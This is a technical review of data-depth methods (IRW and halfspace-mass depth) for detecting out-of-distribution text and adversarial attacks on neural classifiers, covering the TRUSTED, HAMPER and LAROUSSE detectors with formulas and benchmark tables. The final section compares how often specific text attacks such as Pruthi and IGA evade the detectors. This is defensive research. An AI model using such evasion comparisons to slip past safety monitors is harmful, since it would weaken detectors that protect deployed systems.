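# Pablo Piantanida's use of statistical data depth in anomaly and attack detection

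## Data depth and how it flags an unusual input

Data depth is a statistical measure of how central a point is within a cloud of data. A depth function takes a point and a distribution and returns a score, usually from 0 to 1, that is high in the middle of the cloud and low towards its edges. Medians and ranks depend on ordering data from smallest to largest. Data with several variables have no such ordering, so depth orders them from the centre outwards instead. Between 2022 and 2024, Pablo Piantanida and various co-authors used depth to decide whether to trust a trained neural network's answer on a particular input.

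Piantanida comes from information theory and now works largely on the reliability of machine learning. According to his profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute (*Pablo Piantanida*), he is a professor at CentraleSupélec, Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Research Laboratory on Learning Systems in Montréal, which belongs to the French research agency CNRS. Much of the depth expertise presumably came from the statistician Guillaume Staerman. According to his home page (*Guillaume Staerman*), he wrote his doctorate at Télécom Paris on anomaly detection, especially in functional data, where each observation is a whole curve. Staerman's *Publications and Preprints* lists six papers on anomaly detection that he and Piantanida co-wrote, with Pierre Colombo, Marine Picot, Eduardo Gomes or Maxime Darrin as first author.

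### The common recipe

The detectors use an already trained classifier without changing it. As the classifier predicts a class for an input, each of its layers turns the input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The detector takes an embedding, from one layer or several combined, and computes its depth among the embeddings of training examples from the predicted class. It flags the input if this depth score, $s(x)$, is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. Computing the score requires no examples of abnormal inputs. TRUSTED uses depth to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) text, which comes from a different source than the training data. HAMPER and LAROUSSE use it to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the classifier misclassify them.

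Scoring an input within its predicted class matters because the depths below give a cloud of points only one centre. If a training set of ten well-separated classes were treated as a single cloud, its deepest point would lie somewhere in the empty space between them.

The experiments repeatedly report two measures, the AUROC and the false positive rate (FPR). Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, the TRUSTED paper, define the AUROC as the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random abnormal one, $\Pr(s(X_{in}) > s(X_{out}))$. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one, so they also report the FPR, which is the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal inputs. Other papers in the series set the detection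 rate at 90%, which is easier to reach and gives the same detector a lower or equal FPR. FPR figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same detection rate.

### Halfspace depth and its two obstacles

John Tukey proposed the earliest depth function in 1975. Pass a flat boundary through the point, count the share of the data on one side, and turn the boundary until that share is as small as possible. The smallest share is the halfspace depth:

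$$D_H(x,P)=\inf_{u\in S^{d-1}} P\left(\langle u,X\rangle\le\langle u,x\rangle\right)$$

Here $u$ runs over all unit directions in $d$ dimensions and $\langle u,x\rangle$ is the position of $x$ along direction $u$. At the centre of a symmetric cloud, every boundary has about half the data on each side, so the depth is about one half. Near the edge, some boundary has almost no data on one side, so the depth is close to zero.

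The minimum is hard to compute. The quantity to minimise jumps each time the boundary crosses a data point, which rules out ordinary gradient methods. The obvious shortcut, trying many random directions and keeping the lowest share, works badly in high dimension. Clémençon, Mozharovskyi and Staerman (2023), in *Affine invariant integrated rank-weighted statistical depth*, cite an error rate of order $((\log m)/m)^{1/(d-1)}$ for this shortcut with $m$ directions. With $d=768$, a common size for a text encoder's embeddings, a million directions reduce this expression only to about 0.985. Clémençon et al. also object that the score depends on a single worst direction, so noise in that direction affects it directly.

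Even with a perfect optimiser, any point outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing every data point, would have depth exactly zero, because some boundary puts all the data on the other side. In high dimension the hull fills very little of the space, and most new points, normal and abnormal alike, land outside it and tie at zero. Chen, Ting and colleagues (2015) saw a version of this in *Half-space mass*. On three datasets with 617, 649 and 4,702 features, halfspace depth reached AUROCs of 0.68, 0.56 and 0.53, the last two close to guessing. They attribute the failure to the growing share of points on the outer fringe that all receive the same lowest score.

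### Averaging over directions

The detectors rely on two later depths that replace the minimum with an average. Ramsay, Durocher and Leblanc (2019), in *Integrated rank-weighted depth*, studied what is now usually abbreviated as IRW depth. For each direction, project the data and the point onto a line, and take the share of the data on the smaller side of the point. Then average over all directions:

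$$D_{IRW}(x,P)=\int_{S^{d-1}}\min\{F_u(\langle u,x\rangle),\,1-F_u(\langle u,x\rangle)\}\,du$$

where $F_u(t)$ is the share of the data at or below $t$ along $u$, and the integral gives all directions equal weight. No optimisation remains. In practice one draws $n_{proj}$ random directions (a vector of independent Gaussian numbers divided by its own length will do), computes the smaller share along each, and takes the mean. With $n$ training points the cost is of order $n_{proj}\times n\times d$. A point just outside the hull no longer drops to zero, since it still falls inside the projected data along many directions.

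Halfspace-mass (HM) depth, from Chen and colleagues, averages something slightly different. Its definition is

$$HM(x)=\mathbb{E}_{H\ni x}\left[P(H)\right]$$

the expected share of the data in a randomly chosen half of space $H$, given that $H$ contains $x$ and that its boundary cuts through a region $R$ around the data. The boundary does not have to pass through $x$. The algorithm has a training stage, which repeats the following $t$ times: draw a random direction, draw a subsample of $\psi$ training points, project them, pick a cut uniformly between the smallest and the largest projected value, and store the share of the subsample on each side. (A parameter $\lambda$ can widen the interval for the cut; the default of 1 leaves it at the sample range.) To score a new point, project it onto each stored direction, look up the share on its side of the cut, and average.

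Chen and colleagues give the amount of computation as order $nt$ with the full sample and $\psi t$ with subsamples, not counting the work of projecting each point. With $\psi=10$ and $t=5000$, training on a dataset of 567,497 points took 0.07 seconds, compared with 17.7 seconds with the full sample. Scoring does not use the training data again.

They also prove three things about HM depth that halfspace depth lacks.

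- It is concave inside $R$, whatever the shape of the data. Along one direction its slope at $x$ is proportional to $1-2F(x)$, so the score rises until half the data lie behind the point and falls afterwards, and an average of concave functions is concave. Outside $R$ there is no such guarantee.
- Its maximum is a single point, which can serve as a multivariate median, provided the data cover more than a straight line.
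- That median has a breakdown point approaching one half. An adversary who adds points to the data has to add nearly as many as were there already before the median can move arbitrarily far. For the halfspace median the figure lies between $1/(d+1)$ and $1/3$.

On the three high-dimensional datasets above, HM depth scored 0.82, 0.92 and 0.78. It beat halfspace depth on seven of the nine benchmarks. One of its two losses was on a dataset whose anomalies were all in one corner of the space, which suits halfspace depth because it gives all fringe points the lowest scores.

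### The rival score, and a worked example

The main competitor in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean after correcting for the variance and correlation of the features. It becomes a depth by a simple rescaling:

$$D_M(x,P)=\frac{1}{1+(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Seen this way, the dispute between Mahalanobis detectors and "depth-based" ones is a dispute between depths. They differ in what they presuppose. $D_M$ requires a finite mean, a finite covariance matrix and an inverse for that matrix. The inverse does not exist when a class has fewer training examples than the embedding has dimensions, and can be unstable when it has only somewhat more. Colombo and colleagues add that the inversion takes of order $d^3$ operations, and that keeping one matrix per class becomes a burden with many classes.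 IRW depth uses only ranks along projections. HM depth sits somewhere in between, because the spacing of the training values determines where the cuts fall.

Suppose that, along one direction, the training embeddings project to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the test inputs to 3, 9 and 90. The IRW depth at 3 is 0.4, the smaller of the two shares, because three training values lie at or below 3 and two lie above it. (The definition in Clémençon and colleagues counts the value 3 on both sides and gives 0.6, but the difference vanishes with many data points.) For HM depth, the cut is equally likely to fall in each of the four gaps between training values. The side containing 3 then holds 4, 3, 3 or 4 of the five values, for an average share of 0.7. The side containing 9 holds 4, 3, 2 or 1, for an average share of 0.5. The lower half of the table repeats these calculations with the training value 5 changed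 to 500.

| Training values | Test value | IRW | HM | Mahalanobis depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00026 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.996 |

With clean training data, Mahalanobis depth separates 9 from 90 by a factor of 200, while IRW and HM don't separate them at all because a test point's rank stops changing once it passes the last training value. Adding a single extreme value to the training data moves the mean to 102 and increases the variance sharply, so Mahalanobis depth now ranks 90 as the most central of the three test points. IRW and HM still rank 3 as the most central. Their resistance to extreme values in the training set therefore comes with a reduced ability to distinguish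 extreme values in the test set, which are what a detector is looking for.

The HM score along a direction also levels off outside the range of the training data. Beyond the largest training value it stays at (mean − minimum)/(maximum − minimum), and beyond the smallest at (maximum − mean)/(maximum − minimum). In the contaminated example, a test value of −1,000 therefore scores 0.798, almost the same as the 0.799 for the value 3. The breakdown theorem guarantees that the median's location is robust, but it does not cover points outside the data. Small subsamples reduce the problem, since most of them will miss a lone outlier. Even so, when $\lambda=1$ the HM score never falls below $1/\psi$, however far away the point is.

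A real detector averages over many directions, which recovers some of the information lost along a single direction. Projecting a point's displacement from the centre onto a random unit direction leaves only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, or roughly one twenty-eighth in 768 dimensions. A point must therefore be very far out before it lies outside the projected data along most directions, and its score keeps falling until then. The flat stretch in the table also occurs in high dimension, but it starts much further from the centre.

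### What happens when the coordinates change

In 2000 Yijun Zuo and Robert Serfling listed four properties that a depth function should ideally have. It should peak at the centre of a symmetric distribution, decrease along any ray from the deepest point, vanish at infinity, and be affine-invariant, which means that stretching, rotating, shearing or shifting the data and the point together leaves the score unchanged. *Spatial medians, depth functions and multivariate Jensen's inequality* gives a short argument that halfspace depth is affine-invariant. Such a transformation maps the family of all halfspaces onto itself, so the minimum over the family does not change. IRW depth has the other three properties under mild conditions but is not affine-invariant, because stretching the space changes which directions are evenly spread.

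Clémençon and colleagues give a small counterexample. Take three data points, (−1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 1). The points (0, 1) and (3, 2) both have IRW depth 0.25. Double every vertical coordinate and the tie breaks, with depths of about 0.22 and 0.28. (They print 5/24 and 7/24, which comes from treating an angle of 26.6 degrees as 22.5. The order is right.)

Whether this matters depends on the data. *β-integrated local depth and corresponding partitioned local depth representation* (2025) notes that some definitions of depth require invariance only under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. For a network's embeddings, unequal spread between features matters more than a change of units, because nobody reads the coordinates in physical units. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 100 and 1, a test point that is normal on the first and 10 units off on the second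 is ten standard deviations out on the second, and its Mahalanobis depth is 0.0099. But the wide feature dominates nearly every random projection, so the point lies more than one standard deviation from the centre along only about 6% of directions, and plain IRW depth barely detects it. HM depth draws its directions in the same way and has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues advise a larger $t$ for data that are much longer in some directions than in others.

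The affine-invariant version, AI-IRW, circulated from 2021 and was published in 2023. It whitens the data before computing IRW depth, multiplying them by a matrix $W$ with $W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}$ so that the features become uncorrelated with equal variance. Clémençon and colleagues compared AUROC scores on ten standard anomaly datasets. Whitening raised the score from 0.80 to 0.98 on Thyroid, from 0.77 to 0.96 on Smtp, and from 0.84 to 1 on the widest dataset, which has 166 features. The gains on the other seven were small or nil. HM depth did better than AI-IRW on three datasets.

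Whitening brings back the covariance matrix, though, along with the assumptions that IRW depth was supposed to avoid. In simulated data with added outliers, the ordering from AI-IRW with the ordinary sample covariance broke down after only 1% contamination. With a robust covariance estimate, AI-IRW was as robust as plain IRW. TRUSTED uses plain IRW.

The same paper has the most careful account of how IRW estimates behave as the dimension $d$ grows. For plain IRW depth, the worst error over a ball of radius $r$ is, with high probability, bounded by a sampling term of order $\sqrt{d\log(n)/n}$ plus two terms for the random directions, roughly $\sqrt{d\log(rm)/m}$ and $L_p/m$. The square-root terms grow slowly with $d$, but the constant $L_p$, which measures how fast the projected shares can change as the point moves, may grow exponentially. The paper concludes that theory calls for more than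 about $e^d$ directions. Colombo and colleagues cite an earlier form of this analysis for the claim that approximating IRW depth does not suffer from the curse of dimensionality. That claim is too strong as a reading of the bound, but closer to the truth as a description of practice. On 50-dimensional correlated Gaussian data, AI-IRW reached a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true density ordering using 5,500 directions, far fewer than $e^{50}$, which is above $10^{21}$. The paper therefore adopts a working rule of $100\times d$ directions, but its simulations stop at 50 dimensions, so the rule is an extrapolation for embeddings several hundred wide.

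### Depth as a classification loss

*Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) shows that the halfspace depth of a point $z$ is twice the smallest weighted error a linear classifier can achieve when separating $z$ from the data. The data are labelled positive and $z$ negative, and each side has half of the total weight. The best classifier gets $z$ right, because $z$ alone carries half the weight. Moving the boundary towards $z$ until it passes through $z$ cannot increase the number of data points on the wrong side. The remaining errors are the data points on $z$'s side of the boundary, and their smallest share over all directions is the halfspace depth.

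Zero depth outside the hull then means that a linear classifier can separate the point from the data perfectly, which it nearly always can in high dimension. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi propose changing the loss or the set of classifiers, for example to logistic regression or a support vector machine, with a penalty on large weights so that the classifier cannot separate everything. They call the results loss depths. For these two examples, under boundedness conditions, the estimate converges at rate $n^{-1/2}$ in the sample size whatever the dimension. Halfspace depth already has that rate. The slow $1/(d-1)$ rate in the TRUSTED paper is stated in terms of the sample size, but it should be in terms of the number of random directions.

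The support vector machine depth beat the standard one-class support vector machine on seven of nine anomaly datasets, and beat local outlier factor, a common neighbour-based method, on five. Screening live inputs with it takes more computation, because every new point needs its own optimisation, whereas IRW and HM depth need only projections and counts. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi list the TRUSTED and HAMPER papers among the applications of depth, but their own experiments use raw pixels and tables of measurements. How well a loss depth would work on a network's embeddings is an open question.

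## Out-of-distribution text: the TRUSTED detector

TRUSTED applies plain IRW depth to text classifiers. Colombo and colleagues built the classifiers by taking pretrained transformer encoders such as BERT, which are neural networks that process text, and training them further to sort texts into classes. Previous detectors for such classifiers mostly scored only the last layer's embedding. TRUSTED uses all the layers, on the view that the earlier ones also carry information about whether a text is unusual.

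To score a text $x$, TRUSTED first averages its embeddings from the $L$ layers into one vector, $\bar{x}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\phi_l(x)$, where $\phi_l(x)$ is the embedding from layer $l$. It averages the embeddings of each training text in the same way. It then follows the common recipe and scores $x$ by the IRW depth of $\bar{x}$ among the averaged embeddings of the predicted class's training texts.

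TRUSTED can average embeddings across layers only because every layer of these encoders outputs a vector of the same length. Averaging also keeps the result at 768 numbers, whereas joining the twelve layers' embeddings end to end would produce a vector of 9,216.

Averaging across layers adds no weights to fit, so computing the score still requires no OOD examples. Some earlier multi-layer detectors scored each layer separately, then used OOD examples to learn how to weight the scores. TRUSTED does need a threshold when deployed, however. The reported FPR is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts, which can't be set without OOD texts. An operator would therefore have to choose a threshold another way, for instance by accepting a fixed share of false alarms on normal texts.

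(Anyone reimplementing TRUSTED should follow the formula for IRW depth and not the printed pseudocode, which averages the point's rank along each direction without taking the smaller side. Read literally, opposite directions cancel and every point gets about the same score.)

### Experiments and main results

Colombo and colleagues tested the encoders BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on four datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics) and TREC (questions sorted into six types). The eight OOD datasets were these four, each used as OOD data for the others, and four more: two of sentence pairs, one of image captions and one of sentences for translation.

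They objected that earlier studies often judged detectors on a single trained model, so they repeated the training with three random seeds and saved each model at several points during training. They report five checkpoints but list six, from 1,000 to 20,000 steps. The table gives averages in percent over 1,440 configurations, by their count. The softmax score is the classifier's highest class probability, and the energy score combines its logits, the raw class scores.

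| Score | Embedding | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 89.7 | 45.5 |
| Energy | none | 89.9 | 44.9 |
| Mahalanobis | last layer | 93.8 | 19.8 |
| Mahalanobis | all layers, joined | 90.4 | 28.9 |
| Mahalanobis | all layers, averaged | 81.2 | 40.2 |
| IRW depth | last layer | 92.6 | 37.8 |
| IRW depth | all layers, joined | 96.1 | 19.1 |
| IRW depth (TRUSTED) | all layers, averaged | 97.0 | 15.4 |

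TRUSTED performed better on average and varied less across configurations, with an AUROC standard deviation of 4.0 points compared with 9.8 for last-layer Mahalanobis. Its lead in FPR is less certain, because it is only 4.4 points and both standard deviations are around 20. The 1,440 configurations share datasets and training runs, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

### Where the gain comes from

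TRUSTED's result depends on combining IRW depth with averaging across layers. Either change alone made the detector worse than using Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. On that layer, IRW had a slightly lower AUROC than Mahalanobis and almost twice the FPR. Averaging the layers raised IRW's AUROC by 4.4 points but lowered Mahalanobis's by 12.6.

Most of the improvement may be possible without the earlier layers, though. Two further rows of the ablation seem to combine only the last layer with the logits, although the paper does not define their labels. In these rows, IRW depth reached AUROCs of 95.5 and 95.9, the latter with an FPR of 15.5, practically the same as TRUSTED's.

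Colombo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Mahalanobis fails on averaged layers because it relies on the embeddings following a Gaussian distribution, while IRW depth does not. This explanation seems incomplete given their own results. The average is a linear function of the joined vector, and a linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so if the averaged embeddings are not Gaussian, the joined ones cannot be either. Yet Mahalanobis lost only 3.4 points when the layers were joined.

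Whitening could also explain why Mahalanobis distance does badly on averaged embeddings. Mahalanobis distance rescales all directions to equal variance, which magnifies those along which the training texts hardly differ, while plain IRW depth does not. Testing AI-IRW, the whitened version of IRW depth, could help distinguish the explanations because it whitens without assuming a Gaussian distribution. If it also did badly on averaged embeddings, whitening would be the more likely cause.

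### Where TRUSTED does less well

The results depend heavily on what the classifier learned from. The table compares TRUSTED with last-layer Mahalanobis for each training dataset.

| Training data | Texts per class (mean) | TRUSTED AUROC / FPR | Mahalanobis AUROC / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33,675 | 93.8 / 30.7 | 86.3 / 43.0 |
| IMDB | 11,250 | 98.6 / 8.0 | 93.3 / 19.3 |
| TREC | 818 | 97.6 / 12.2 | 99.0 / 4.4 |
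| 20 Newsgroups | 753 | 98.4 / 8.0 | 97.6 / 10.1 |

On SST2, TRUSTED wrongly flagged three in ten normal texts when set to catch 95% of the OOD ones, a rate that would be hard to accept in a working system. The alternatives did worse, and the energy score wrongly flagged 76.2%. On TREC, however, Mahalanobis had about a third as many false alarms as TRUSTED.

In the table, Mahalanobis did best on the two datasets with the smallest classes, and its large deficits came on the two with plenty of data. This also weakens one argument for depth, that Mahalanobis should struggle with small classes because it has to invert a covariance matrix. The two datasets with plenty of data are both two-class sentiment tasks. Perhaps a classifier that only has to separate praise from complaint discards much of what a text is about by its last layer, and averaging recovers some of it from the earlier layers.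 Nobody has tested this explanation here, but it would fit what happened as training went on.

Colombo and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning made detection worse for every method on every encoder, except Mahalanobis on RoBERTa. FPR worsened more than AUROC. Classification accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 steps on three of the datasets and 6,000 on 20 Newsgroups, so they recommend stopping early. On RoBERTa, Mahalanobis overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 steps. TRUSTED's overall lead on that encoder (96.3 against 91.7 AUROC) combines results from early and late checkpoints, so it is weak evidence that TRUSTED would do better on a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned for a long time.

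### A rerun with more classes

The most damaging evidence against TRUSTED comes from the same research group. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reran the method on a broader benchmark, with 27 datasets in four languages and up to 150 classes, and TRUSTED lost its lead. IRW depth on averaged layers reached an AUROC of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.64, against 0.92 and 0.25 for last-layer Mahalanobis. As in the original paper, averaging layers raised the AUROC of IRW (from 0.66 to 0.74) and lowered that of Mahalanobis (from 0.92 to 0.80).

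Some of the drop may come from having fewer training texts per class, which makes ranks coarser. The scoring rule also changed. TRUSTED scores a text only in its predicted class, while the framework in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* scores it in every class and keeps the lowest anomaly score. For IRW, the printed formula uses depth as the anomaly score without the required minus sign. As printed, it selects the class in which the text is least central and then treats high depth there as anomalous. The code may well use the correct sign, but the formulas leave it unclear how much of the 23-point fall in AUROC is due to depth.

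### Later work on text

Depth has not become a standard baseline for text. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) describes TRUSTED in its review of earlier methods, but recent comparisons tend to use Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and energy scores. In *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, published a year after TRUSTED, Seegmiller and Preum (2023) present themselves as the first to apply statistical depth to such embeddings. Their depth is two minus the average cosine distance between a text and the rest of its corpus. They use it to pick examples for a language model's prompt and to compare human-written with synthetic text.

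Part of the old benchmark has since become easy. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports near-perfect detection of texts from clearly different sources, including pairs with 20 Newsgroups as the training data, using a likelihood ratio from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. SST2 remains difficult for small encoders that rely on softmax scores. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), the best BERT ensemble averaged an AUROC of 77.6 on SST2 and 71.0 on Yelp and Amazon reviews. TRUSTED scored 93.2 with BERT on SST2, but the two papers' OOD datasets only partly overlap, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

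Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, criticise the averaging step in many detectors. Within a layer, a transformer produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these detectors represent the text by the mean of those vectors, whereas TRUSTED averages across layers. In their toy example, each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average, including depth, can separate them. Two texts could in principle also have different embeddings at each layer but the same mean across layers. The *AP-OOD* experiments do not address how often that happens.

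AP-OOD replaces the plain mean of the tokens with a weighted one:

$$\bar{z}=Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top}w)$$

The columns of $Z$ are the token embeddings, $w$ is a direction learned from normal texts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along $w$. The detector computes this for many directions and sums the squared deviations from the training data. If $\beta=0$, all tokens count equally, and the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance when there are as many directions as dimensions. AP-OOD therefore refines TRUSTED's main rival. It can also train without OOD examples, but Hofmann and colleagues chose settings such as $\beta$ on a validation set of OOD texts, so it relies on OOD data more than TRUSTED does.

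Using the input embeddings of a model that summarises news articles, AP-OOD achieved an average AUROC of 98.9, compared with 88.4 for Mahalanobis. The gain was smaller for English-to-French translation, from 71.0 to 74.8. The baselines include no depth function, so the experiments do not directly compare AP-OOD with TRUSTED.

### Generative language models

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the detectors on Pythia-160M, a generative language model that is tiny by current standards. AP-OOD reached an average AUROC of 86.7, compared with 77.6 for perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model finds a text) and 67.8 for Mahalanobis. Even AP-OOD accepted more than half of the OOD texts at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts.

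TRUSTED needs a predicted class, so it cannot be applied unchanged to text generators. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, point out that the nearest equivalent is the next token, and that there are about a hundred times more possible tokens than classes in a usual classification task. They also report that a generator's embeddings do not form a single cluster, as the Mahalanobis distance assumes. IRW depth also has only one centre, so it would presumably have the same problem.

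Their own detector uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. One version averages these distributions over the generated text and measures how far the result is from the closest such average in a reference set. In a test on BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, they asked for translations into English and treated German as the OOD language. This version reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis distance. The comparison did not include a depth score.

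Scores on text embeddings have also done poorly as safety filters for language models. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores and found that their false positive rates typically exceeded 80%.

Access is another obstacle. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids hidden-layer scores because many large models do not expose their layers, and because the scores can require a lot of computation even when the layers are available. For open models, the computation seems a weaker objection to TRUSTED, since the network already computes the layer embeddings when it processes a text. The reference cloud is harder to obtain. Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data of large language models are often proprietary, and so broad that it is difficult to find texts that clearly fall outside them.

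## Adversarial attacks on image and text classifiers: HAMPER and LAROUSSE

An adversarial example has to change the classifier's answer, but it does not have to resemble the training examples of the class it is assigned to. Detecting attacks with depth relies on this. A detector can flag an altered input that lands at the edge of the wrong class, where depth is low, but a threshold on depth will miss one that lands in the middle, where depth is high.

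### HAMPER

Picot, Granese and colleagues (2023) introduced HAMPER, a detector for attacked images, in *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*. HAMPER takes halfspace-mass (HM) depths from the classifier's layers and passes them as features to a second model, which learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. The more common approach compares a single depth score with a threshold. HAMPER's second model needs attacked images for training, but in principle it could also learn that an unusually high depth is suspicious.

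Picot and colleagues evaluated HAMPER on four benchmark datasets and reported its gains over the best competing method for three of them. On SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs), AUROC improved by 13.1% and FPR at 95% detection by 29.0%. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of object, AUROC improved by 14.6% and 22.6%, and FPR at 95% detection by 25.7% and 49.0%.

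These gains are large partly because the rival methods did badly. AUROC cannot exceed 100, so a gain of 22.6% on CIFAR100 means that the best rival scored at most 81.6 if the gain is relative, or at most 77.4 if it is in percentage points. If the gains are relative, the best rival scored at most 87.3 on CIFAR10 and 88.4 on SVHN.

How much information the detector had about the attack matters just as much. *HAMPER*, Picot's code repository for the paper, contains an "attack-aware" version and one abbreviated to "ba", presumably for "blind to attack". An attack-aware detector trains on the kind of attack used to test it, while a blind one has to generalise from other attacks. The headline gains are not labelled as either.

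The repository, which has ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 image classifiers, also includes one sample result, for the attack-aware version on CIFAR10 against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses the classifier's gradients. With a perturbation limit of 0.03125, about 3% of the pixel range, HAMPER gave clean images an average score of 0.979 and attacked ones 0.015. The AUROC was 100 and the FPR was zero. A perfect result against one attack, known in advance, is weak evidence of how well HAMPER detects other attacks, as the MEAD results below show.

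### LAROUSSE

LAROUSSE uses no attack examples. Colombo, Picot and colleagues developed it in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) from a Mahalanobis detector that Yoo and colleagues had published the year before. Like that detector, LAROUSSE applies the common recipe to the last layer's embedding, but it replaces the Mahalanobis distance with HM depth.

LAROUSSE has only a threshold to tune for each new dataset, but calling it "hyperparameter-free", as they do, is an overstatement. They themselves call the threshold a hyperparameter, and HM depth has three more settings. They fix these at 10,000 random directions, subsamples of 32 and a cut width $\lambda$ of 0.5, on the grounds that the approximation is not very sensitive to them.

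The width of 0.5 confines each cut to the middle half of the subsample's range. For 32 points from a bell curve, the range extends about two standard deviations either side of the middle, so the cuts fall within about one standard deviation of it. The score along a single direction therefore stops changing closer to the middle than it would with the default width of 1, though in 768 dimensions this may rarely matter.

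LAROUSSE's speed advantage may also not carry over to deployment. Colombo and colleagues found HM depth faster to compute than the Mahalanobis distance, but they timed the scoring of a single point against a dataset, which includes the full time needed to invert the covariance matrix. A deployed detector inverts it once per class. After that, a Mahalanobis score takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, about 0.6 million for $d=768$, whereas LAROUSSE takes on the order of $10{,}000\times d$, about 7.7 million.

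### The STAKEOUT benchmark

To test LAROUSSE, Colombo and colleagues built STAKEOUT, a benchmark of nine text attacks, three datasets and two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa). The datasets are SST2 and IMDB, as in the TRUSTED experiments, and AG News, which sorts news items by topic. Three of the attacks alter characters, for instance by simulating typos. The other six replace words with synonyms or other plausible substitutes. Generating the attacks is slow, averaging 800 tries per text, which is one reason the team released them as a benchmark.

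Each test used two separate sets of texts, one for the clean examples and one for the attacks, of which only those that fooled the classifier were kept. The baselines were the Mahalanobis distance, computed on either the last layer or the logits, and a perplexity score from GPT-2, a small language model. The FPR is measured at 90% detection, so random guessing would give an FPR of 90%.

| Score | Computed on | BERT AUROC / FPR | RoBERTa AUROC / FPR |
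|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | text | 76.1 / 58.4 | 77.7 / 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis | last layer | 88.8 / 49.7 | 89.9 / 44.1 |
| Mahalanobis | logits | 90.1 / 32.3 | 90.0 / 31.9 |
| HM depth (LAROUSSE) | last layer | 92.0 / 32.1 | 93.4 / 29.0 |
| HM depth | logits | 91.9 / 35.8 | 92.8 / 32.1 |

LAROUSSE's false positive rate (FPR) is 15 to 18 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance on the last layer, but the gap is much smaller when Mahalanobis uses the logits. LAROUSSE's AUROC is then 1.9 points higher on BERT and 3.4 on RoBERTa, while its FPR is only 0.2 and 2.9 points lower, with standard deviations above 20. Using the logits also removes one argument for depth, that it avoids inverting a covariance matrix. A two-class classifier has two logits, so the matrix is two by two and inverting it takes almost no computation.

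Averaging over datasets hides a reversal.

| Dataset | LAROUSSE AUROC / FPR | Mahalanobis on logits AUROC / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 88.7 / 42.8 | 81.6 / 52.4 |
| IMDB | 96.6 / 14.5 | 94.2 / 18.6 |
| AG News | 92.8 / 39.8 | 94.8 / 23.9 |

Either the task or the plentiful training data could explain TRUSTED's large leads on the two sentiment datasets. AG News also has plentiful data, with 30,000 training texts for each of its four topics, yet Mahalanobis did better than the depth score there, which points to the task. However, this is only one dataset, the depth was different from TRUSTED's, and the two scores were nearly level on the last layer.

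False alarms are a serious problem whichever score one prefers. If one text in a hundred were an attack, LAROUSSE's average false positive rate on BERT would mean flagging about 35 clean texts for every attack caught.

### Which attacks get through

On SST2, LAROUSSE's FPR ranged from under 10 for one attack to over 70 for another. The next table shows the false positive rates for BERT, averaged over the datasets. (LAROUSSE's nine figures have a mean of 37, not the 32.1 in the main results, so the two sets of averages must select or weight the runs differently.)

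| Attack | What it changes | LAROUSSE FPR | GPT-2 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | characters | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| TextBugger | characters | 32.7 | 46.7 |
| IGA | words | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| Kuleshov | words | 47.0 | 65.1 |
| PWWS | words | 28.6 | 53.7 |
| BAE | words | 22.9 | 73.0 |
| TextFooler | words | 18.3 | 48.6 |
| TextFooler, adjusted | words | 7.9 | 70.3 |

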